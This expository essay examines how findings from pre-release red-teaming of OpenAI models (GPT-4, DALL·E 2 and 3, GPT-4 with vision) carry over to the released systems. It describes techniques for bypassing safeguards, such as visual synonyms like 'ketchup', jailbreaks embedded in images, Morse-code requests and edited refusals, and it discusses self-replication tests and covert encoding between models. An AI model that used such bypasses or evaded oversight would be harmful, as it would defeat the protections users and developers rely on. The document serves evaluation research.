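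Hendrycks and Frase asked for different things. More testing before launch would have helped with prompt injection, because OpenAI already knew about it and could have tested its safeguards. It would have helped less with problems that depended on plugins nobody had built yet. A register of incidents would have been more useful for those.

### How much tools can add

The warnings include no estimate of how large the effect of tools might be, but Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to make one in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They studied ways of improving a model after its initial training, including tools, better prompts, and programs that turn a model into an agent. Different studies had measured these improvements on different tests, which made them hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a single measure,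 the compute-equivalent gain.

The idea is to ask how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the addition. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with a tool. If a model without the tool would need an amount C′ to reach the same score, the gain is

C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the tool improved the score as much as training with five times the computing power would have done.

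Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. It did better than GPT-3, a much larger model without the tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. They estimate that OpenAI used about 20 times as much computing power to train GPT-3. Since GPT-3 still scored lower, a model without the tools would have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's training computing power to match it. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% of the computing power of its original training.

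WebGPT, an OpenAI model with a web browser, is closer to ChatGPT with browsing. Davidson and colleagues put its gain at more than 13 on a question-answering test, for about 0.01% of the computing power used in the original training. They cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million. At the same proportion, the computing to teach GPT-4 to use a browser would have cost about $5,000, excluding salaries.

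The gain applies to the test in question, so these figures don't mean that a browser made GPT-4 thirteen times as capable, or as good as a model with thirteen times the training. A calculator improves a model at arithmetic, without the broader improvement that extra training usually brings. Toolformer's gain was smaller on another set of questions, where the researchers compared it with a model that had used only about seven times as much computing power.

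The estimates also may not carry over to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues took all their data from existing studies of older and mostly smaller models. They say they have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative as a group. They also don't know how the gains change as models get larger. A larger model might already know many of the facts that a small one has to look up, which would make a search engine less useful to it. But some of these techniques only work well once a model is large enough.

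The limited evidence on GPT-4 itself is consistent with this. The released model completed two more of the tasks set by Beth Barnes's team when it had a browser and could delegate work to copies of itself, but the test was much too small to estimate the size of any gain.

Low costs make this harder for a developer to control. Very few companies could afford to train a model like GPT-4, but many people could connect one to new tools, as White did during the red teaming. A developer testing a model before release can't know everything they will build. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. How large the buffer should be is hard to say. Researchers had measured large gains from some combinations of techniques, but Davidson and colleagues thought it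 unclear how much such combinations could improve a model in total.

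## Image features held back at launch: DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 with vision

OpenAI announced web access for ChatGPT nine days after it released GPT-4, but was slower to release its image features. In April 2022 it gave a few hundred people access to DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and opened it to everyone more than five months later. In March 2023 it showed that GPT-4 could respond to pictures, but it kept that feature from nearly all users until September.

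Holding a feature back gives outsiders time to test something close to the final product. Many outsiders used late versions of these systems before general release, but most were ordinary users. The experts OpenAI asked to look for harm generally worked on earlier versions, and the published figures for the launch versions come from OpenAI's own tests.

### DALL·E 2's first testers

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the radio station KQED that the company had worked with people from universities and civil society groups who had already thought deeply about problems such as disinformation, bias and violent images.

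Testing before release was a change for OpenAI. It had let selected companies use GPT-3, its earlier text generator, commercially while scholars were still examining the model for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Vox in 2021 that testing and release had so far happened in parallel, but "maybe that should change for future models".

The version of DALL·E 2 that the researchers tested already had some safeguards. They got past the ones against sexually explicit images by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, harmless words that lead to a picture the safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before it released the preview, so the researchers had tested a more permissive system than the one the first users got.

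Users could still get around DALL·E 2's filter by rewording a request. In *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter article summarising OpenAI's account of the risks, Fawzi gives the example of a man with blood all over his shirt. The model would not draw him, but it would draw a man with ketchup all over his shirt, which looks much the same. A filter that checks only the request can't easily stop this without also blocking innocent requests for ketchup. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that early versions of DALL·E 3 had the same weakness, with "red liquid" in place of "blood". OpenAI concluded that it needed several layers of safeguards, including filters that check the finished picture.

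OpenAI also released DALL·E 2 with biases it knew about. The program mostly drew nurses as women and chief executives as men, and the weddings and restaurants it drew tended to be Western. OpenAI had made the gender bias worse when it removed sexual images from the training data to reduce harm, because DALL·E 2 then drew fewer women in general. The red team and the first users therefore probably saw much the same biases.

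One of the red team's main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI did so, and Vox reported that about 400 people had access. They were OpenAI employees, board members, and academics and artists the company had chosen. They could not use the pictures commercially.

OpenAI's account of the risks, *DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations*, covered only this limited trial. Its opening lines, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describe "initial findings" and an "ongoing Preview". OpenAI later acknowledged in the DALL·E 3 card that its analysis had covered only the moment when the program generates a picture, not how people would use the picture afterwards. This left out much of the risk of a realistic fake, which could do far more harm in the news than on its maker's computer.

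### From 400 users to everyone

OpenAI expanded access to DALL·E 2 in steps, and the evidence it offered became thinner as the number of users grew.

| Date in 2022 | Change | Evidence that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Preview for about 400 people | Tests by 23 outside researchers and a published account of the risks |
| May | Up to 1,000 new users a week | Experience from the first 3 million images |
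| July | Beta release to more users; a new technique to make pictures of people more diverse | An internal evaluation of the technique |
| September | Edits to pictures of real faces; end of the waiting list | OpenAI's statement that its safeguards had improved |

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) says that by 18 May the company had used lessons from early users to improve its text filters. Those users' three million images are far more than 23 researchers could have made and checked by hand, and they show what people ordinarily ask for. They are weaker evidence of what someone determined to get around the filters could do, because OpenAI had chosen the early users for being trustworthy.

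The July change affected what users saw without necessarily changing the model. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that the system applies when a request mentions a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. Outside researchers noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to be secretly adding words such as "black" and "female" to requests, according to a news report summarised in the AI Incident Database. If they were right, a February test of how the program drew lawyers was out of date by late July, even if the model had not changed.

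OpenAI reported that, with the technique, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The size of this improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate, since the figure would fit an increase from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%.

Allowing edits to real faces probably added more risk than any other step. DALL·E 2 could change part of a photograph while matching its textures, shadows and reflections, and Fawzi lists harassment and bullying among the dangers OpenAI had identified. Until September, users could not upload pictures of people. OpenAI cited better safeguards when it lifted the restriction, but no results from new outside testing are known to have been published with either this step or the end of the waiting list. The February tests could not substitute for new ones because OpenAI had since changed its filters.

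OpenAI argued for releasing in steps because testing can't predict everything. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that it was "valuable to get in contact with reality". Vox's reporter answered that many of the problems were already well known, so it was not clear that the chance to learn more justified even a limited launch. The reporter has a point about bias, which OpenAI had documented in April but didn't address until July. Brundage's argument is stronger for the filters, since OpenAI could hardly have predicted all the ways people would word their requests. He also said that some researchers at OpenAI wanted to release DALL·E 2 because competitors were catching up.

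### GPT-4 with vision and the Be My Eyes trial

In March 2023, OpenAI published exam results for GPT-4 with image input, which it calls GPT-4V, in the GPT-4 technical report. It published its safety analysis of GPT-4V six months later. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists the two documents separately. During those six months, the public could find out how well the model answered exam questions with diagrams but not how it responded to a photograph of a stranger.

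OpenAI started with a single partner, Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision. Together they built Be My AI, which describes photos that a user takes with a phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August 2023. By September there were 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

The testers found that the model made basic errors, sometimes with great confidence. One reported that it "very confidently told me there was an item on a menu" that wasn't there. A sighted user could have checked the menu, so such mistakes matter more often for these testers. OpenAI reports, without giving error rates, that errors became less frequent and less severe during the trial, and that testers noticed better descriptions and better reading of printed text. Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the tool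 to read prescriptions, check food for allergens or cross the street.

The trial also showed that many testers wanted descriptions of faces, including those of friends, relatives and themselves, a problem that a search for harmful answers might have missed. OpenAI was wary of providing these because of privacy law and the risk of bias. It said it was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone, so its blind users might eventually get answers that ChatGPT refused to give. Results from the app are therefore only a partial guide to ChatGPT, even where both used the same model.

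A second group, of more than a thousand early users, tried GPT-4V over three months. OpenAI studied samples of their requests from July and August, looking particularly at attempts to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs. About 20% of the sampled requests asked for a general explanation or description of an image. The company used what it learned to adjust its tests and safeguards, so the version it released in late September differed in some ways from the one these people had used.

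### What the experts found in GPT-4V

OpenAI thanks 25 outside experts by name in the GPT-4V system card for testing its models "at early stages of development". One of them, Lauren Kahn, had also tested the text version of GPT-4.

Some of the experts studied how well GPT-4 with vision read scientific images. It could follow complicated diagrams from research papers, but it sometimes joined two neighbouring labels into a term that doesn't exist, or missed mathematical symbols. It gave flawed instructions for making a dangerous synthetic opioid and misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structure. OpenAI concluded that such errors limited the model's usefulness to a criminal. That is reasonable for this version, but the errors offer little protection because the next version might make fewer of them.

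Medically trained testers got both right and wrong answers to the same question about the same kind of scan. In one example, the model's answer depended on which side of the picture was the patient's left. Scans conventionally show the patient as if facing the viewer, so a model that doesn't apply this convention may place a disease on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI said the current version was not fit for any medical use.

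GPT-4 with vision usually refused to write about a well-known hate group if the user named it. Testers could get around this by using a less familiar name or a symbol, and the model would sometimes write a song or poem praising a hate figure when given only a picture. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases but not all. Testers also showed the model two state flags and asked which state to move to, and it favoured whichever flag came first.

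The GPT-4V card, like the GPT-4 card, often leaves unclear which version a finding belongs to. OpenAI says that "early versions" readily produced stereotypes when testers asked the model to choose between options and explain its choice. For example, when asked to advise a woman in a picture, an early version talked about her weight. OpenAI attributes most other findings simply to "GPT-4V". The findings on hate groups probably still applied at launch, because OpenAI says the model's refusals on that topic were incomplete, but it is less clear whether the chemistry findings did.

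OpenAI did not repeat its whole assessment of GPT-4 for the version with vision. For weapons and self-replication, it wrote that GPT-4V "inherits the assessment" of GPT-4 because images do not meaningfully change what the model can do in those areas. This is doubtful for self-replication. In ARC's test, GPT-4 had turned to a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the GPT-4V system card warns that a powerful CAPTCHA solver could let AI systems use services intended for people. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on CAPTCHAs but gives no score. The inherited assessment also came from early text-only versions of GPT-4, so ARC had tested neither the released GPT-4 nor the version with vision.

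### The before-and-after results for GPT-4V

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with vision distinguishes between GPT-4V-Early and GPT-4V Launch, much as OpenAI had done with the text model. It shows examples from both side by side and charts progress in refusing forbidden requests. But most of the numbers in the card's text describe only the model after safety work.

OpenAI could get GPT-4 with vision to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify a person in a photo, and could reduce its accuracy on them to 0%. The test photos showed celebrities, members of Congress and, as examples of private individuals, OpenAI employees. After further training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for "ungrounded inferences", conclusions a picture can't support, such as someone's personality type.

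The text gives earlier and later figures only for the style of refusals. OpenAI wanted refusals to be concise, and the share that met this standard rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. These large increases concern the wording of refusals and don't show whether the model had become more likely to refuse.

The high refusal rates also depend on the test questions. OpenAI made training examples by replacing the most harmful phrases in harmful written requests with pictures, such as a knife for the word "kill", and it built some of its tests the same way. A model could do well on such tests and still be misled by pictures in other ways. For ungrounded inferences, OpenAI trained the model on examples from its red teamers, and it doesn't say how different the test requests were from those examples. The 100% refusal rate is good evidence that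 the model had learned to refuse this kind of request, but it doesn't show that nobody could get round the refusal.

Another attack was to put forbidden instructions inside an image, where filters that read only typed text would miss them. To test this, OpenAI turned a large set of known jailbreaks into screenshots. It also added software that reads any text in an uploaded picture and passes it to the usual filters. With this protection, GPT-4V refused 100% of a set of forbidden requests in screenshots, which was the company's target. A tester with the model alone would have seen a lower rate if any of those refusals came from the added software.

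OpenAI gives no figure for how often the launch version refused harmless questions about people, the problem the Be My Eyes testers had complained about. A refusal rate of 100% can't measure this. OpenAI called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect" and said it hoped to make them more precise.

### The same comparison for DALL·E 3

In October 2023, OpenAI published its system card for DALL·E 3, which it was adding to ChatGPT. The card compares an early version with the launch version, and its before-and-after result is clearer than the one in the GPT-4V card. When OpenAI gave the model 500 machine-written requests for pictures of public figures, 2.5% of the early version's images showed a public figure, and none of the launch version's did.

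OpenAI then tried 500 early-user requests that it had found likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% got through. These requests were less explicit. For example, the early version had sometimes drawn a real celebrity when a user asked only for "a famous pop-star". The difference between 0% and 0.7% is small, but it suggests that machine-written requests may be easier to catch than those of real users, so tests that rely on them may understate how many requests get through.

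OpenAI sometimes launched a version that was less safe than another it had tried. To make its pictures of people more varied, the company tested several combinations of instructions and automatic rewriting, and scored how well each met its goals. The system scored 60.8 without these changes and 77.1 with the best combination. OpenAI launched a combination that scored 64.0, partly because the others were slower.

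DALL·E 3's red teamers tested a system closer to the released product than the people who had tested GPT-4 with text. They used it through both ChatGPT and the API, which had different safeguards, and OpenAI took its published examples from ChatGPT. But the system still changed after some of the tests. One example shows a fake Missouri birth certificate, with a note that the current system refuses the request.

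### How much the delays helped

Staged release worked best for finding faults that appear in normal use. The Be My Eyes testers kept using GPT-4V as OpenAI improved it, and by September thousands of them were probably using a model close to the launch version. Their reports are better evidence about everyday errors than a few weeks of expert testing on an early checkpoint would have been.

The delays helped adversarial testing less. OpenAI does not report that outside experts attacked the final version of DALL·E 2, GPT-4V or DALL·E 3 after its last safeguards were in place. GPT-4V's initial training ended in 2022. If it ended by August, as GPT-4's did, OpenAI had more than a year before it launched ChatGPT's image feature. That was enough time for a final round of outside tests, so the lack of one seems to have been a choice.

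OpenAI partly made up for this by reusing what the experts had written. Ahmad and colleagues report that for DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like the red teamers' and turned them into automatic tests that it could run on later versions. For its next image generator, OpenAI (2025) converted thousands of the testers' conversations into such tests and measured how often its safeguards let forbidden pictures through and how often the system refused harmless requests.

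This lets a company check an old attack against a new version within hours. It can't replace a person trying to defeat the new safeguards, because people devised every attack in the test to defeat the old ones. For example, OpenAI had known about visual synonyms since early 2022 and could have tested for "ketchup" repeatedly, but someone still had to think of "red liquid".

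## Which findings carried over to the released systems

A test before release is evidence about the version the testers had. How much the public can learn from it about the released product depends on what the developer changed afterwards and on whether the model succeeded or failed in the test.

| Case | What testers had before release | What the public got | Known differences | Public claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
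| GPT-4, expert red team | GPT-4-early, then precursors of GPT-4-launch | GPT-4-launch, with text input only | More training, more complete refusals, monitoring and bans | OpenAI: GPT-4-launch is "significantly safer" than GPT-4-early |
| GPT-4, ARC's replication test | Several early versions, without fine-tuning | GPT-4-launch | Longer context, better problem-solving | OpenAI: "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself |
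| Bing Chat | GPT-4 alone, then the whole chatbot, tested by Microsoft | A preview that Microsoft changed daily | Much longer conversations than Microsoft had planned for | Microsoft: numerous rounds of red teaming came before the preview |
| ChatGPT plugins | Plugins with an unidentified version of the model | A browser, a code tool and a growing list of outside plugins | New plugins and new combinations of them | OpenAI: it was using the red team's findings to restrict risky behaviour |
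| DALL·E 2 | A version with weaker filters | A limited preview, then open access | Stronger filters, more varied pictures of people, edits to real faces | OpenAI: lessons from the preview had improved its safety systems |
| GPT-4 with vision | Early versions for experts, later ones for ordinary users | Image input in ChatGPT | More refusal training, software that reads text in pictures | OpenAI: the model "inherits the assessment" of GPT-4 on weapons and self-replication |
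| DALL·E 3 | An earlier system, through ChatGPT and the API | DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | Further refusals and filters | OpenAI: the launch version drew no public figures in a test of 500 requests |

The two weakest claims in the table are about replication and GPT-4 with vision. In both, OpenAI used a failure by early text-only versions as evidence about a later model. Its claim about DALL·E 3 is much narrower, but it comes from a test of the version that people could use.

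### When the tested version succeeded

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a model's success at a task as a lower bound on its abilities. A later version can usually do the task too, because further training seldom removes much knowledge. For example, post-training barely changed GPT-4's average exam score.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 contains a small piece of direct evidence that the released model kept some knowledge relevant to weapons and would provide at least the less harmful part of it. The section on weapons includes an answer from GPT-4-launch to a question about where to find the genetic sequences of anthrax toxins. The answer named a public database. OpenAI notes that this information is available online and is not specific enough to recreate a dangerous substance.

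The inference usually holds, but not always, because training can also make a model worse at something. GPT-4 lost 13 points on one economics exam after post-training, and its June 2023 version no longer attempted step-by-step reasoning on a problem where the March version had. The inference is especially uncertain when the success was rare. One success in 30 attempts proves that success is possible, but at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as 0.17%, or about one in 600. Further training might make such an ability reliable or remove it.

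A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. When the released GPT-4 refused part of a task in the later tests by Beth Barnes's team, the supervisors edited its answer. Kinniment and colleagues give an example in which the supervisors replaced "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. This was usually enough to prevent further refusals. The edits never added information about the task, so whatever the model did next came from abilities it already had. People using ChatGPT can't edit its answers this way and would need a jailbreak to reach the same abilities.

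Positive findings also depend on help and tools. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could connect a Rutgers University email address with a phone number that had a New Jersey area code, and explain the connection. OpenAI concluded that people might use the model to identify private individuals if they combined it with outside data. GPT-4 could make such connections at release, but ChatGPT did not yet have a browser to find the data. The finding therefore applied to developers who supplied the data before it applied to ordinary users.

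### When the tested version failed

Failures are much less likely to carry over, even between two tests of the same model. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In the first results, the model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of the memory a program has set aside. Another group, Project Naptime, then ran the same model in new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

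Nobody had retrained the model between those tests, so GPT-4 Turbo could already do much better than the 5% suggested. Outside testers in 2022 also had the problem that OpenAI was still training GPT-4.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure is not, by itself, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. They add that a model which barely fails at each part of a task might learn the missing parts from text in its prompt, so failing every part separately doesn't prove that it can't do the whole task. Failures are still some evidence. A model that can't start a task is probably further from finishing it than one that fails at the last step, and the released GPT-4 later failed most of the tasks that Barnes's team set. But before assuming that another version would fail too, one has to know why the tested model failed and whether that reason still holds.

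OpenAI later changed several of the things that testers had given as reasons for GPT-4's weaknesses. For example, OpenAI lists the limited context window among GPT-4's main weaknesses for cyber operations, but the released version with the largest window could take in about four times as much code as the version Labenz tested.

The weapons experts often got vague, impractical or wrong answers, particularly when they asked for instructions with many steps. The model also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. OpenAI says these weaknesses could delay or sabotage an attempt to build a weapon. But GPT-4's gain on TruthfulQA suggests that post-training was reducing such errors, so relying on them for protection would have been unwise.

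A small change might remove other failures. One of the four agents in the study by Kinniment and colleagues got stuck in a loop on more than half of the tasks it did not complete, repeating itself without trying a new fix. The researchers thought this could depend on small changes in the scaffolding, the fine-tuning or the randomness of the model's output.

Some failures should last longer. If a model lacks a fact because its training data didn't include it, the next version will probably lack it too, unless later training supplies it or someone connects that version to the web.

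### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that testers give an early version of a model 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and that it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰

The testers want the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with what they saw. By the usual standard, that is the value of p at which 30 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

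(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

They can therefore be 95% confident that the tested version succeeds in at most about 10% of attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives this approximate upper limit.

The calculation applies only to the version that was tested. To extend it to the released version, the testers must also assume how much the developer's further training and tools could raise the success rate. The table gives the resulting limits after 30 failures and, for comparison, after 300.

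| Assumption about the released version | Highest success rate after 30 failures | After 300 failures |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the tested version | 9.5% | 1% |
| Succeeds at most twice as often | 19% | 2% |
| At most 26 percentage points better | 36% | 27% |
| Succeeds at most six times as often | 57% | 6% |
| Could be better by any amount | 100% | 100% |

Two of these assumptions come from METR's experiment, in which post-training raised GPT-4's success rate by 26 percentage points, or roughly sixfold. Both descriptions fit the data, but for the invented model, adding 26 points gives a limit of 36%, while a sixfold increase gives 57%. After 300 failures, adding the points gives the higher limit. Even with a good measurement of how much an earlier model improved, the testers would have to guess whether the new model would improve by the same number of points or by the same ratio.

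Running more tests on the early version helps only under some of the assumptions. If the released version could be 26 percentage points better, the upper limit on its success rate can't fall below 26%, even if the early version fails every test.

The ratio has a different weakness. If the tested version never succeeded, multiplying its success rate by six still predicts that the released version will never succeed. Suppose the task needs 10,000 tokens of context and the tested version has room for 8,000. That version might fail 3,000 times in a row, while a released version with a longer context might succeed quite often. OpenAI reported this sort of increase in context length between ARC's versions of GPT-4 and the final one.

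The 95% figure also accounts only for chance variation in the test. If the developer is 80% sure of its assumption about later improvements, it can't be 95% confident in the limit for the released version, however many attempts the testers make.

Attempts in real tests are rarely independent. Kinniment and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, to make the agents' behaviour easier to reproduce. Under that setting, 30 attempts at one unchanged task would be nearly identical. A broken tool or a poor prompt could also spoil all 30.

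A low success rate may not be very reassuring if people can keep trying. A model that succeeds 9.5% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

In its system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI later reported a result similar to this example, a score of 0% over 100 trials on tasks related to autonomous replication. If these had been 100 independent attempts at one task, they would have put the tested version's success rate below about 3%. But OpenAI used several tasks, including setting up an open-source language model on a cloud service, and some were simplified or came with hints. At best, the limit applies to the average over that mixture of tasks. GPT-4o also completed some of the steps, which the score doesn't reflect.

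### When an unprotected version gave a harmful answer

OpenAI learned from GPT-4-early's answers about killing people or laundering money what its safeguards had to stop. A single harmful answer is enough to show that a safeguard is needed. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that safeguards must at least cover the abilities a model has shown, and that nobody can be sure how much further they need to go.

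What the public encounters depends on how often people make harmful requests, how often the released model refuses them, and whether filters or bans stop those who persist. Testing an early version without safeguards reveals almost nothing about these factors. A journalist who reported one of GPT-4-early's answers as ChatGPT's would have been wrong in most of the cases OpenAI published.

Findings about bias in early versions carried over to the released products better than findings about help with committing crimes did. GPT-4 and DALL·E 2 both still had social biases after their release.

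Readers can't always tell whether a finding carried over to the released system. OpenAI writes that "some versions" of GPT-4 tended to hedge when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. It doesn't say whether the released version was one of them, though it could have checked in a few minutes.

### When a safeguard worked

The success of a safeguard in a test is perhaps the easiest finding to apply too broadly, because the safeguard may depend on the model, the software around it and the form of the request. For example, OpenAI says in a note in the GPT-4 system card that GPT-4 sometimes accepted picture requests when they were written in Morse code, though it refused the same requests in English. Shane Jones, a software engineer, was the first to point this out publicly. The note mentions DALL·E 3, so OpenAI must have added it months after GPT-4's launch.

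Testers could have established that GPT-4 refused a request in English without learning how it would respond to the same request in Morse code. They could not have tested GPT-4 with DALL·E 3 in March 2023, because that image generator did not come out until October. GPT-4's refusals were already inconsistent, and connecting it to DALL·E 3 gave that inconsistency a new consequence.

OpenAI repeated its refusal tests on GPT-4 with vision and reports that the model refused forbidden written requests as well as the text-only model did. This was better than its handling of self-replication, where it adopted the old conclusion without testing again.

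A released system can perform differently from the version tested, even when the two are very close. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* that exact figures for the model in use may vary slightly with system updates, the final parameters and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). "Slightly" is reasonable for a small adjustment, but GPT-4's June 2023 update made a popular jailbreak much less effective.

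The June update also shows that later changes to a model can fix a safeguard as well as break it. Similarly, Labenz had broken an early safety-trained version with simple tricks. His finding was useful to OpenAI, but by his own account it no longer described how the released model handled violent requests.

### Was the early version a worst case?

The GPT-4 system card often describes the behaviour of GPT-4-early because, according to OpenAI, that version reflects the risks of GPT-4 "when minimal safety mitigations are applied". The best argument for relying on tests of early versions is that the developer only adds protection after them. If experts find the danger tolerable in a model that will help with nearly anything, the public version should be no more dangerous. The gap between the two versions would then make the tests a more cautious measure of risk.

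The argument works well for a model's willingness to help with harm. Testers who don't have to get around refusals can spend all their time finding out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart say that testing for misuse requires testers who are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, and suggest that access to models without safety training is one way to give them an advantage. If GPT-4 had kept refusing Lauren Kahn's requests, her mild verdict on it would have been poor evidence of what someone with a good jailbreak could do.

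Findings about criminal misuse may not carry over when a model's abilities change, because how much a criminal can get from a model depends on what it can do as well as on how readily it complies. GPT-4-early was more willing to help than the final version but in some ways less capable, and it lacked the tools that OpenAI soon added. If a developer later allows fine-tuning, customers may be able to add skills to a model and weaken its refusals at the same time.

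A worst-case test of GPT-4 would have used the final model, with the best available tools and no refusals. Kinniment and colleagues came closer to this than ARC had in its first test, though they did not use fine-tuning or plugins. They overrode the model's refusals partly to get some idea of what people might do with it if they could fine-tune it to be more malicious.

Some risks may also be worse in a more accurate and better-behaved model. OpenAI observes that false statements can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people who find it reliable on familiar subjects start to trust it on others. GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts in general, and 29 points higher at avoiding them when working from a given text. Its remaining errors were probably harder to notice as a result. OpenAI adds that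 the model's habit of hedging may also lead people to trust it too much. An expert who caught GPT-4-early making frequent mistakes was therefore testing a model that people were less likely to overtrust.

Refusals can themselves cause harm. OpenAI gives the example of a model that refuses to write discriminatory text about one group but writes it about another. A model without refusals would presumably write both, so testing it can't reveal this unequal treatment, which appears only after the developer adds the safeguard.

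Some harms don't show up in any single copy of a model and depend little on which version the red team had. OpenAI gives the example of several banks that might ask GPT-4 about risks to the economy, get similar answers and make the same mistake together. The company also acknowledged that even a harmless preview of DALL·E 2 could encourage others to invest in related technology, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

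Finally, the worst-case argument holds only if testers find most of what attackers would. Most of the experts who tested GPT-4 had a working week or less to do it. Barnett and Thiergart, writing about the tests of 2024, thought it extremely likely that evaluators were overlooking important dangers or failing to draw out the models' full abilities. For risks from a model acting on its own, as in ARC's test, they thought testers would need to do more than match human attackers, because the model might use abilities that no person had managed to bring out.

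So the early version was close to a worst case for willingness to help with harmful requests, which was one part of the danger. OpenAI could fairly have claimed that GPT-4-launch was less likely to comply with such requests than the version the experts tested. It had no comparable basis for claiming that the released model, and the tools that followed, were no more capable than that version.

### Early findings as a way to change the product

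Early testing can still be useful when the tested version is quite different from the product, because the developer can act on the findings. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. Ahmad and colleagues report that this led OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt or compress a message so that another could read it. In 2024, testers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI then developed safeguards against this and a test to detect it. For DALL·E 2, the researchers' advice influenced who received the first release and how the filters worked.

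The early version did not have to predict the final one for these tests to be useful. An unwanted imitation of someone's voice is worth knowing about in April even if the developer has fixed it by August, and it may be easiest to find in a worse model.

But the defence covers only some of the findings. A developer can fix a harmful answer, but when testers fail to make a model replicate itself, there is nothing to fix and the result is mainly useful as reassurance. The differences between the tested and released versions matter as much as ever for that purpose.

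For a reported problem to be fixed, the developer also has to act and the fix has to work. After reporting his fraud prompt, Labenz ran it again on each new version, and it kept working. OpenAI could have done the same with all the harmful requests its experts had submitted, and published how many still worked on GPT-4-launch.

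## How testers, developers and regulators have tried to close the gap

OpenAI later published some of the before-and-after figures that it had left out for GPT-4, and outside testers began to get versions closer to the released product. Developers also started to account for the possibility that a model might improve after its tests. By 2026, outsiders could sometimes test the final checkpoint, though often for only a few days.

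### Safety margins and repeated tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards a model would need once tests showed it had certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to repeating the tests whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It would also repeat them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic wanted the tests to give a warning while a model still had only one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

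Suppose a model only just stays below the warning level at one test. By the next, its effective compute may have grown by a factor of four, which leaves a reserve of

6 / 4 = 1.5

This small reserve has to cover anything the schedule misses, such as a new tool introduced between two tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that some tools produce gains several times larger than the reserve. A compute margin therefore suits the gap from further training better than the gap from tools. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval for fine-tuning and similar improvements to six months.

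OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. It called for tests at every doubling of effective compute and separate scores for a model with and without mitigations.

Both companies have since tested several versions of the same model. OpenAI (2025) reports in the GPT-4.5 system card that it ran automated tests throughout training, on early post-trained checkpoints, and again on the launched model. It describes the scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

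For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidates. It generally repeated every test on every snapshot. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on cybersecurity or autonomy, but none was best at everything. Anthropic included the scores from all of them in the report that its leadership used to choose the safeguards, so a strong result from an early version counted even if a later version did worse. This approach is sensible because training can remove abilities as well as add them, but it can't account for abilities that a model gains after the last test.

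Anthropic also left a safety margin when it decided how to release Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give the kind of help with weapons that called for stricter safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with those safeguards.

A schedule of tests covers only the risks on the developer's list, and the list can change. In February 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for persuasion. Two months later it revised its framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). The next system card, for the models o3 and o4-mini, has ratings for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no new rating for persuasion.

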